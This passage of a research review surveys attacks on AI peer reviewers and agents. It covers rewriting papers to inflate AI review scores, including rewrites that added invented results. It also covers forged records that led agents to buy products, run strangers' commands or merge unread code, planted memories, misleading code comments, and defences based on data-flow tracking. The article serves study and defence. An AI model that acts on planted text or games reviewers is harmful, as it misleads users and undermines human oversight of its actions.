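The argument has two weak points. First, perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how clear it is. An abstract that names the two rivers and states the forecast error is clearer than one that claims "strong performance", but names and numbers are harder to predict. Second, the definition of soundness also covers whether the evidence supports the central claims, so an abstract that states its claims more precisely could deserve a higher score. In their rewriting prompt, Li and colleagues asked for better clarity and precision and for "well-grounded claims".

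### One automated rewrite of the whole paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested a much simpler attack, which they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, asked for an improved version, and sent the result back to the AI reviewer. They did not search for the best rewrite or try again, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They used 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and combined four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for 24 conditions. Review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition.

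However, the rewrites changed more than presentation. The prompts instructed the model to resolve every weakness in the review, add missing content and aim for a score of 10. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem that the original did nothing to prove, which is at best an overclaim. Because they inspected only five papers, it is unclear how much of the 0.45 points came from such additions.

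Compared with the words they removed, the rewrites added 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust", and 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests". AI reviewers may therefore not be responding to boldness alone.

### Comparing edits with a second review of the same paper

Since AI reviewers are inconsistent, some scores will rise even if nobody edits the papers. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third of them had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed every paper and then edited it in response to the review. For comparison, the same model repeatedly reviewed the unedited papers. The table shows how the overall score compared with that of the first review, on a scale from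 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

| Editing instructions | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only repeated reviews | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Anything that helps, including fabrication | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic edits and for 27% without any edits, so the edits explain only about 9 percentage points of the increases. They also prevented some decreases. Their overall effect was statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations. It was larger for rejected papers, whose scores rose in 42% of cases and fell in 19%.

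The instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues had no significant effect at the strict threshold Hatzel and colleagues chose (p < 0.001). Hatzel and colleagues had removed the parts of the prompt that might lead to substantive changes, so some of the original gain may have depended on added content. But the two studies also used different reviewers and scales. Baumann and colleagues' reviewers could give scores such as 6.3, which register small improvements that a half-point scale would miss.

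Hatzel and colleagues also applied edits without checking whether they had raised the score. The same model, acting as a critic, checked only that each edit was of a permitted type and that the text to be replaced matched the paper. An attacker who kept only the edits that raised the score would probably get higher scores.

### Repeated revision guided by the reviews

Yang and colleagues built an attack on AI reviewers that can rewrite most of a paper's prose but must leave the data, figures, equations and results unchanged. In each round, one part of the system reads three AI reviews and lists their recurring praise and complaints. Another part chooses among more than 20 strategies, such as repositioning the paper against related work, and edits the source file. The system then obtains three new reviews, and a separate language model compares them with the previous ones. The system keeps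 the edit only if the reviewer has become more positive about the paper's strengths without becoming much harsher about its weaknesses, and a combined measure of scores and comments has improved. The attack runs for up to eight rounds.

The benchmark contains over 500 unpublished preprints with middling AI scores. An attack succeeds if it raises a paper's score by at least one point on ICLR's ten-point scale. On average, the attack succeeded on 75.1% of papers and raised scores by 1.21 points. Claude Sonnet 4's average score rose from 3.80 to 5.27, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 4.18 to 5.42, and GPT-5-mini's from 5.12 to 6.03.

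Yang and colleagues also compared four methods on a subset of the papers. The table shows the average gain, with the success rate in brackets.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper, after Baumann and colleagues | +0.33 (30.0%) | +0.25 (28.3%) |
| Optimised abstract, after Kaneko | +0.46 (36.7%) | +0.27 (30.0%) |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of strategies | +0.90 (53.3%) | +0.55 (41.7%) |
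| Their own attack | +1.53 (86.7%) | +1.02 (73.3%) |

The comparison slightly disadvantages Kaneko's method, which had only eight rounds of three candidates here instead of 32 rounds of eight. Still, as in the other studies, a single rewrite gains a few tenths of a point, and repeated revision with feedback gains much more.

Here too, keeping the highest-scoring of several versions can inflate the result, because the scores are noisy. Yang and colleagues report that a reviewer's three scores for the same paper typically had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28, so noise alone can't explain a gain of 1.21. When models other than the one used in the attack reviewed some of the revised papers, the average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 on the same papers when the attack model reviewed them. The smallest gain for any pairing of models was 0.13 points, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed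 papers optimised against GPT-5-mini.

The attack increased praise more reliably than it reduced criticism. The reviewers became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds. They became less severe about its weaknesses in 68.4% and more severe in the other 31.6%, so attempts to answer a criticism often backfired. In 15.8% of the rounds where the score rose, the criticism also became harsher.

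One paper proposed a quality measure for dimensionality reduction, which compresses data into fewer variables, and tested it on two datasets. The first review criticised it for having "only two datasets" and gave it 3 out of 10. The attack changed the paper's wording to call the datasets "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated that phrase among the paper's strengths and gave it a 6, although it still listed the narrow experiments as a weakness. The flood team's phrase "diverse real-world conditions" would be the same kind of rewording.

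Concrete gaps in a paper's experiments, such as the use of a single dataset, limited the gains, and the scores of these papers tended to level off around 5.0 to 5.5. On the ICLR form, 5 means just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 means just above it, so many of these papers still fell short of acceptance.

### Which kinds of framing change the score

Yang and colleagues conclude that reframing works better than polishing. The system kept 49.3% of the revisions that repositioned the related work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion, but only 27.8% of those that polished the prose and 26.5% of those that added a formal algorithm box. But the system chose its strategies in response to each review and often combined several in one round, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one strategy.

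*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that varies one aspect of a paper's rhetoric at a time. It used 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, chosen to cover the range of human scores evenly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in 12 ways, pushing each of six aspects in two opposite directions. Five AI reviewers then scored the rewritten papers under a standard prompt and a strict one. If being rewritten by a language model raised scores regardless of framing, it should do so in both directions, so the gap between them shows the effect of the framing. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score on a ten-point scale.

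| Aspect, with the two directions | First direction | Opposite direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broad or narrow framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: listed prominently or worked into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
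| Vocabulary and syntax: sophisticated or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion with a better design. Emphasis on evidence and novelty made a difference, but elaborate vocabulary made almost none. For novelty and scope, most of the gap came from penalties for modest wording. If the flood team wrote that its method "may be useful on rivers similar to these two", it would probably lose more than it could gain by sounding bolder. An AI reviewer with this bias disadvantages careful authors even when nobody is attacking it.

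The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the presentation of results throughout the paper. Automatic checks protected citations, code and some equations, but the only safeguard for the findings was an instruction in the prompt to preserve them. Some rewrites may therefore have changed more than the framing.

Li, Wang and colleagues also found that low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high scores tended to fall, whichever direction the rewrite went. They gathered about 42,000 reviews of 4,200 manuscripts from five reviewers under two prompts, or roughly one review for each combination of manuscript, reviewer and prompt. A single very low score is often partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be higher. This regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern. It may also have contributed to Li and colleagues' finding that papers with low initial ratings are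 easier to inflate, although they averaged eight reviews per paper, which should make the effect smaller.

More elaborate rewriting didn't reliably help. When the models reframed all six aspects favourably at once, Claude Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained only 0.03. A second rewrite guided by an AI review did no better than a second rewrite without one. The guided rewrite used one review from the rewriting model itself, and nothing in the process discarded failed edits, which may explain the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues' success with feedback.

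The strict prompt instructed reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently reduce the effect of framing. For the framing of evidence, the gap between the two directions grew from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one.

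### Newer and stronger reviewers

Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini. The August 2026 study by Li, Wang and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so its results are more relevant to recent systems. The gap between favourable and unfavourable versions, averaged over all six aspects and both prompts, was about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5, 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 5, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the three smaller models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini). This fits the idea that stronger models are less affected by framing, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

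Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to lower its score when either model rewrote a paper to change a single aspect, even when the change was meant to favour the paper. An author who used this attack without knowing which model would review the paper could therefore end up with a lower score.

Stronger reviewers were still affected. Under the standard prompt, two rounds of rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8, with a review in between, raised the average score GPT-5.5 gave by 0.38 points and the share of papers it rated 6 or higher by 21 percentage points. A small shift can change many decisions when scores cluster near the threshold. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and none applies a search as persistent as Kaneko's or Yang and colleagues' to GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

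### Fabricated research as a contrasting case

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fabricated science can fool AI reviewers. Its system writes a whole fabricated paper on a given research topic, using several strategies to make it convincing. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review the paper against acceptance thresholds calibrated on ICLR 2025, and GPT-5 checks for integrity concerns.

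A paper with invented experiments tests whether a reviewer detects false data, not whether it is swayed by rewording or reframing. A reviewer that accepts such a paper has treated the experiments as real, and its judgement might have been sensible if they were. By contrast, when a reviewer raises its score for a reframed paper, it has weighed the same real evidence differently.

In Hatzel and colleagues' experiment, allowing the editing model to invent results worked less well than cosmetic editing. But the model rarely did so and mostly added detail about methods, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from inventing evidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a determined fraudster could achieve.

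### Whether a clearer paper deserves a higher score

The obvious objection to these experiments is that the edited papers may be better than the originals. Review forms include questions about presentation, and a clear abstract helps readers understand what the evidence shows. An AI reviewer might therefore be right to give a clearer paper a higher score.

Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering adds no new experiments, has no human oversight and is optimised for the AI reviewer's preferences. They add that even if it makes papers clearer, it also makes them more alike. These are good reasons for a conference to dislike the practice, but they don't show that the new scores are wrong, because an automatic rewrite can still fix a confusing introduction.

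Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can justify a better review but argue that the changes they saw go beyond what clarity justifies. Their best evidence is the paper with two datasets, where the reviewer began to praise what it had criticised even though the revised paper still had only two. This example is convincing, but it is only one paper, and the new description could be informative if the datasets really do complement each other. Their human audit also found that the revisions often altered a paper's conclusions and main claims, so some scores may have changed because the claims did.

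The paired rewrites by Li, Wang and colleagues address the concern about clarity differently. A cautious claim of novelty can be as clear as an assertive one, so a reviewer that responded only to clarity would be unlikely to prefer the assertive version. This argument is weaker for rewrites of the evidence, because playing down the comparisons may also make the results harder to find.

Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the edits game the review or improve the paper. They note that clarifications probably don't improve the core of a paper, which suggests gaming. But they also note that their most successful setting restructured papers, which could help readers. They call for a study in which human reviewers assess both the original and the edited version of many papers.

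The experiments on abstracts and whole papers did not test whether human reviewers would also score the rewritten versions higher. Kaneko comes closest, by comparing AI scores with those of ICLR's human reviewers, who had read only the original versions. On average, the AI reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points below the human scores and the optimised versions roughly one to two points above them. Human reviewers would be unlikely to add more than a point for a paraphrased abstract, so much of that gain is probably undeserved. Rewriting a whole paper could plausibly raise human scores too, so without those scores we can't tell how much of a gain like Yang and colleagues' 1.21 points is undeserved.

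## Experiments with false data and AI agents

An AI agent's task usually has a right answer, so researchers can tell more easily than in peer review when planted text has misled the model. Experiments show that planted text without a command can make an agent do the wrong thing while it carries on with the user's task, and that most defences against commands do little to prevent this. But the clearest results come from attacks that forge records. Attacks that only make a false or flattering claim range from having no measurable effect to succeeding almost completely.

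### Forged records

Choi and colleagues tried data injection, which passes off an outsider's text as a trusted record, on commercial products. In one demonstration, a user asked a web agent to summarise a shop's product reviews. One review imitated the format in which the agent's software lists the buttons on the page, and the agent clicked the button for buying the product, mistaking it for a link to more reviews. In another, a user asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and the agent ran a stranger's command because the comment containing it appeared to come from the maintainer. A coding agent also merged a contribution without reading the code, because a forged record indicated that the agent had already read it.

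These attacks worked on web agents from Anthropic and Google and on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but their explanations repeated the misreading, so the user had little reason to refuse.

To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to the 935 instruction injections already in AgentDojo and ran both sets against an agent using GPT-5.2. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases, depending on the defence. The table shows how often data injections succeeded, meaning that the agent took the action or gave the answer the attacker wanted.

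| Defence | Approach | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks that the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the labels in trusted records | 28.7% |
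| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts the agent's actions by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

The defences that look for something suspicious did worst. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck missed 94 of the 108 data injections and gave the right reason for only one of the 14 it flagged. Such checks have little to detect because the agent is still doing what the user asked.

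Restricting what the agent can do, or what untrusted data can influence, helped more. Walter and colleagues had expected data-only attacks to get past CaMeL, and nearly a quarter got past its normal version, partly because a bug lost track of where some data came from. The strict version stopped them all, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. The agent completed far more tasks with Progent (81.4%) and the randomised names (83.3%). Most of the attacks that still worked against the randomised names added a fake item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, which the agent then included in a total.

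The gap between 0.7% and 50.0% is weaker evidence about these defences than it seems. With no added defence, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the instruction injections, so nearly all of its resistance came from its own training. Those injections also came from an established benchmark, whereas the data injections were new. Walter and colleagues found that commands work much more often when an attacker refines them over many attempts, so better commands might have closed part of the gap.

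The experiment also doesn't measure subtle changes of meaning, because data injection depends on forged structure. In a separate test on six models, Choi and colleagues found that a complete forged record fooled the models in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while one whose parts didn't fit together fooled them in 11.8% to 20.0%. The results show that a system can resist nearly all the commands in a benchmark and still fall for an attack that contains no command. They don't show how it would respond to a flattering description, because a reworded abstract contains no forged record.

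### False claims in seized evidence

Digital forensics provides a case closer to pure meaning. Investigators have begun to use LLMs to search seized computers and phones, where the suspect may have written much of what the model reads. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, classify what a suspect can do to a piece of evidence by its effect on whoever, or whatever, reads it:

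- Destruction: the evidence no longer exists when the examination starts.
- Hiding: the reader doesn't find it.
- Obstruction: the reader finds it but can't process all of it.
- Modification: the reader believes something false because of altered, invented or misleadingly placed evidence.
- Injection: the reader obeys an instruction in the evidence, or an exploit takes over the software.

Modification covers false data, and injection covers attacks written as instructions. The researchers point out that the same sentence can belong to either class. If a file contains a statement that someone has already verified it as irrelevant, a human examiner will treat this as a claim to check, but an LLM may treat it as an order to skip the file. A paper containing the claim that it meets every acceptance criterion raises the same problem.

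In their first experiment, Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a simulated disk, along with a note made to look like an image classifier's output that labelled the animals as triceratops. They then asked Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, whether the disk contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The model answered no and cited the note. The forensic software had passed every file to it as text, so it couldn't see the photographs. When the researchers gave it access to the images, it detected the contradiction and rejected the false label. Image access did not stop the attack on the other model they tried.

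This is only a proof of concept. Each reported experiment was a single run, and the note also told the model to disregard the earlier label, so that instruction, rather than the false claim, may have changed the answer. In wider testing, the attacks often failed because the model never opened the note, and they worked less often on larger models.

The other two experiments used commands, one to write a false error report on the investigator's computer and one to contact an outside server. In the server experiment, the model's reasoning mentioned that the note might be an attack, but the model complied anyway. A stronger model's ability to recognise manipulation may therefore not be enough to protect it.

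### False memories

Some assistants store notes from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones when the user asks a question. An attacker who can add to these notes can plant either a command or a falsehood. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in two memory systems, A-mem and Mem0, using questions about long conversations. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table shows the change in average F1 relative to the same system without planted notes, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

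| Planted memory | A-mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful command to deny having any information | −27.1% | −71.5% |
| False statement that no information exists | −13.9% | −72.9% |
| Contradiction of a stored fact | −10.1% | −50.1% |
| Garbled text resembling a genuine memory | −9.1% | −44.3% |
| A genuine memory with its words shuffled | −6.3% | −38.4% |

Piehl and colleagues conclude that instructions do the most damage. But they count the second row as an instruction, although it only states that no information exists. On Mem0, that statement did slightly more damage than the forceful command, so in that system a falsehood was at least as harmful as an instruction.

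In the last two rows, meaningless text did nearly as much harm as contradictions. Both systems retrieve only ten memories per question by default, and planted text that resembles the genuine memories can displace them. Much of the loss may therefore come from missing information rather than false information.

In a second attack, the researchers planted one invented answer for each question, without using the stored conversations. This attack better isolates the effect of false information, because the planted answers made up about a tenth of the stored memories and so probably displaced few genuine ones. F1 fell by 40% to 52% across three models and both memory systems. Geng and colleagues' planted falsehoods had a similar effect on a model that answers from retrieved passages. Piehl and colleagues tested no injection defences, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, so their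 results show how much damage planted falsehoods can do to small, undefended models.

### False audit comments in code

The best evidence that models can resist false claims comes from code review. Programmers write comments to explain their code, and the computer ignores these comments when it runs the program. An attacker could use a comment to claim that unsafe code is safe. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested such comments on eight models, using 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java that each contained one security flaw. The models looked for the flaws first without comments and then with misleading ones. The misleading comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code, cited invented records, or said that some other system made the code safe.

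| Model | Flaws found without comments | Flaws found with misleading comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
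| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton used McNemar's test, which considers only the verdicts that changed. If the comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. For Sonar Pro, five of the seven changes were new misses. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 2⁷ ≈ 0.45

where 1, 7 and 21 are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of seven changes can go the less common way. No model came close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest value, 0.22, was for DeepSeek Chat, which found more flaws with the misleading comments than without them.

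The test could have missed a small effect on any one model, since even five new misses and no new detections would have given p = 0.06. But with the comments, the eight models together had 48 new misses and 53 new detections, so a large general effect is unlikely. More elaborate comments, such as detailed records of invented security reviews, didn't reduce detection either, although Thornton tried these on only 30 of the programs. At least one of the standard comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, so the models were resisting some commands as well as false claims.

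One weakness is the scoring, which counted a flaw as found if the response contained any keyword from a prepared list. Some misleading comments name the flaw they deny, so a model that repeated the comment could get credit for a detection. Thornton argues that such errors cancel out because the same keywords applied with and without comments. This doesn't quite follow, since only the misleading comments could add a keyword this way. Thornton checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one that echoed the comment, so the problem is probably small.

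Other features of the code seem to matter more than comments. Thornton found that models tended to miss the same difficult flaws, such as those that depend on the timing of two operations, whatever the comments contained. *Adversarial deception*, by the internet company Cloudflare, reports a similar result for malicious code. Detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over three megabytes, regardless of the comments.

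### Loaded descriptions of code changes

Franklin and colleagues give the example of a page that calls a product the industry standard, which is loaded wording rather than an outright falsehood. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, studied similar wording in code review and got very different results from Thornton's.

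Mitropoulos and colleagues first gave four models 247 files with known flaws. When the reviewer's own prompt described the code as free of the flaw in question, the share of files flagged as vulnerable fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. The largest drop was GPT-4o mini's, from 97.2% to 3.6%. But the models tended to flag most files, whether or not they contained the flaw. Even under a neutral prompt, they flagged between 68% and 97% of files in which the developers had already fixed it. When the researchers checked by hand and counted only files where the model had identified the real flaw, the drop was 28 points for GPT-4o mini and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less than 4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The false description was also in the operator's prompt, which a model has good reason to trust and an outside attacker can't normally edit.

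Their second experiment tested wording that an attacker could supply. Programmers who propose a change to shared code attach a description of it, so the researchers proposed changes that brought back old flaws and described them as improvements. GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4, approved 6 of 34 such changes and gave an unclear answer on another 6. The researchers counted both groups as successful attacks, for a total of 35%. They had chosen these 34 because all four models in the first experiment missed them under the strongest wording, so the rate for ordinary flaws may be lower.

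When Mitropoulos and colleagues told Copilot to ignore the descriptions, it detected the flaw in all 12 cases where the attack had succeeded. They take this as proof that the descriptions caused the misses. It is good evidence, but they didn't try neutral descriptions, and they repeated only the reviews that had failed, some of which might have improved on a second attempt anyway.

An experiment on Claude Code, an agent that reviews code changes on its own, used 17 past flaws from ten real projects and let the attacker revise the description of the change up to three times after reading the review. The attack succeeded in 88% of cases. Removing the description and telling the agent to ignore the remaining notes restored detection in 94%. The descriptions combined reframing with overclaiming by arguing that unsafe changes were safe.

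*Sevra-Bench* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark for this situation, in which the attacker writes both the code and the accompanying text.

It is difficult to estimate how often people plant such wording for agents to read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injected commands and confirmed about 12,000 injections. The search would have missed a page that only overpraises a product, because such a page contains none of these phrases. In the paper's trials, models complied with the injected commands at most 8% of the time, which gives anyone seeking favourable treatment a reason to try persuasion instead.

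### Why the results differ

Thornton suggests that models resist false comments because they can compare them with the code, whereas the quality of a scientific paper is a matter of judgement. The rhinoceros photographs support the first part of this explanation, since Gemma accepted the note when it had only text and rejected it when it also had the photographs. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, with the flaw visible in the code. A model that retrieves two conflicting memories has no comparable way to check which is true.

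Whether a claim can be checked also seems to matter in code review. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that one fixed comment saying the code was safe reversed 2.6% to 17.3% of correct verdicts. False claims tailored to each program, which the reviewer couldn't check against the visible code, reversed over 90%. The lower range is compatible with Thornton's null result because it counts only verdicts that went from right to wrong. In Thornton's experiment, Llama 3.3 lost 12 of its 72 correct verdicts (17%) but gained 11 new ones.

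But some of Thornton's comments also made claims that the models couldn't check, such as that a separate system had already made the input safe, and the comments had no measurable effect overall. Revision may explain part of the difference. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them, while the attacks on scientific papers and the most successful attacks on code review used feedback from the reviewer.

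Being able to check a claim also doesn't guarantee that a model will check it, or that checking will settle the matter. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewer that came to praise a paper's two datasets already had access to the facts. The type of question may matter. There is a definite answer to whether a line of code lets an outsider read a database, but deciding whether two datasets, or the flood paper's two rivers, are enough requires judging how much weight to give a known fact. Framing can change that weight without contradicting anything.

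Some of Mitropoulos and colleagues' cases were of this second type. Many of the flaws Copilot reviewed came from removing a minor safeguard, which a description could present as unnecessary. Copilot could see that the safeguard was gone but still had to decide whether the code needed it. Peer review consists largely of decisions like this, so Thornton's result is more reassuring for code with obvious flaws than for scientific papers.

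## Defences that do not depend on finding an instruction

A defence can also work without recognising the attack. One strategy is to assume that outside text will sometimes mislead the model and limit what the model can then do. This can protect AI agents well, although it makes them less useful. It does little for an AI reviewer, because the reviewer's main output is a judgement. The other strategy is to make the judgement depend less on presentation. That suits AI reviewers better, but it has only partly succeeded in tests so far.

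### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking labels every value an agent handles with its source. When the agent computes a new value from an old one, the label carries over. A policy specifies which labels each tool accepts. The system does not need to detect hostile text, because the label depends only on who could have written the text.

The strict version of CaMeL stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' tests. CaMeL divides the work between two models. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe how one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any outside data. A second, "quarantined" model reads the outside data and extracts values but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.

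*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system called PFI that uses a similar division. Its trusted agent sees a placeholder, such as #DATA0, instead of the outside text. The agent can pass the placeholder to a tool, and the software substitutes the real text just before the tool runs. If the text needs interpreting, a second agent with few permissions reads it and returns its answer as another placeholder. PFI alerts the user when outside data is about to enter a tool that the second agent has no permission to use.

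SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, has a model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A program then checks the plan. Every value has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I, which measures how far the system can trust it. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d)

The first condition keeps secrets away from tools that aren't cleared to receive them. The second keeps untrusted data out of tools that require trusted data. When a value depends on several others, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.

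### A bank account number in an email

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, which arrived by email. An attacker has replaced the account number in the invoice without adding any instruction.

Let data from the user's request have an integrity of 1 and data from emails an integrity of 0. The payment tool requires 1. The check then works as follows:

1. The planning model writes a plan to find the invoice, extract the account number and pay.
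2. The account number gets an integrity of 0 because it comes from an email. Having a model extract it doesn't raise this.
3. The payment combines the user's request with the account number, so its input has an integrity of min(1, 0) = 0.
4. The tool requires 1, so the payment can't go ahead.

SPA determines this from the plan alone and rejects the whole plan. PFI would instead show the user the account number, where it came from and what the agent is about to do with it. The user could then compare the number with the one on an earlier invoice before approving the payment.

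Outside data can also influence an action indirectly. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's usual account if the email describes the bill as overdue. The account number is now trusted, but the decision to pay depends on the email. SPA assigns the email's low integrity to every step that depends on that decision, so it also blocks this payment. CaMeL's strict version tracks such influence too.

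A genuine invoice would fail the same check, because its account number has the same label. Somebody still has to decide whether the number is right, and the system only ensures that the payment isn't made without confirmation. Confirmation can fail if the user approves without looking, or if the agent's explanation is wrong, as it was when Choi and colleagues attacked coding agents. PFI reduces the second risk by showing the raw data and its source instead of the model's interpretation.

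### The cost in usefulness and policy writing

On AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent with PFI completed 61.9% of its tasks without falling for an attack, compared with 12.4% for an undefended agent. If attacks are ignored, the undefended agent completed 81.4%, so PFI reduced its usefulness by about 20 percentage points. The agent with PFI also took 63% longer and processed 91% more tokens.

No attack succeeded against PFI, but Kim, Choi and Lee counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system warned the user. They acknowledge that users may approve alerts blindly. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. They report no false alarms, but they count an alert as false only if the data was trusted or the operation wasn't sensitive. A harmless email can therefore trigger an alert that counts as correct, and a user who sees many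 of these may stop reading them.

Checking the labels in SPA also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs stopped at the check, typically because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input. The checks lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 0.4% to zero, because the attacks in this test were commands and writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. Planning in advance wouldn't have stopped the altered account number, so the test probably understates the value of the labels.

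Somebody also has to write policies that are strict enough to stop attacks but loose enough to allow ordinary work. Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically with high accuracy. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, or raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. In the invoice example, the system could compare the account number with the supplier's record and ask the user only if they differed.

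### Sources and sinks in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a related approach called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a way to influence the system (a source), such as a web page, and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink), such as sending information to a third party. Similarly, in OpenAI's refund example, a company limits the refunds that a customer service worker can issue instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie.

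A safeguard called Safe Url protects one kind of sink. It is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, for example by following a link. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to proceed. In the restructuring email example, this could stop the agent from sending the employee's details, whether the email ordered the transfer or merely described it as normal procedure.

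OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safe Url works, but says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses to send the information. Safe Url also wouldn't help against a page that biases a product recommendation, since that attack doesn't send the user's information outside the conversation.

### Why a score is harder to protect than a payment

The payment policy can let the agent read the email while keeping the account number out of the payment tool. A policy can't separate an AI reviewer's score from the paper in the same way, because the score has to depend on the paper. If the review instructions have an integrity of 1 and the paper has an integrity of 0, every score based on the paper has an integrity of min(1, 0) = 0, including the correct one. A policy that blocked low-integrity scores would therefore block all reviews.

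PFI treats the final answer as a sensitive output and alerts the user if the answer contains outside data, so it would raise an alert for every review. The editor would learn only that the review depends on the paper. The labels would also be the same for the original flood paper and the copy with the reworded abstract, since the same authors wrote both.

Data-flow tracking can still stop a paper from making the AI reviewer send confidential submissions elsewhere or change another paper's score. It can also prevent a score from triggering an acceptance without human approval, but the score itself may be wrong.

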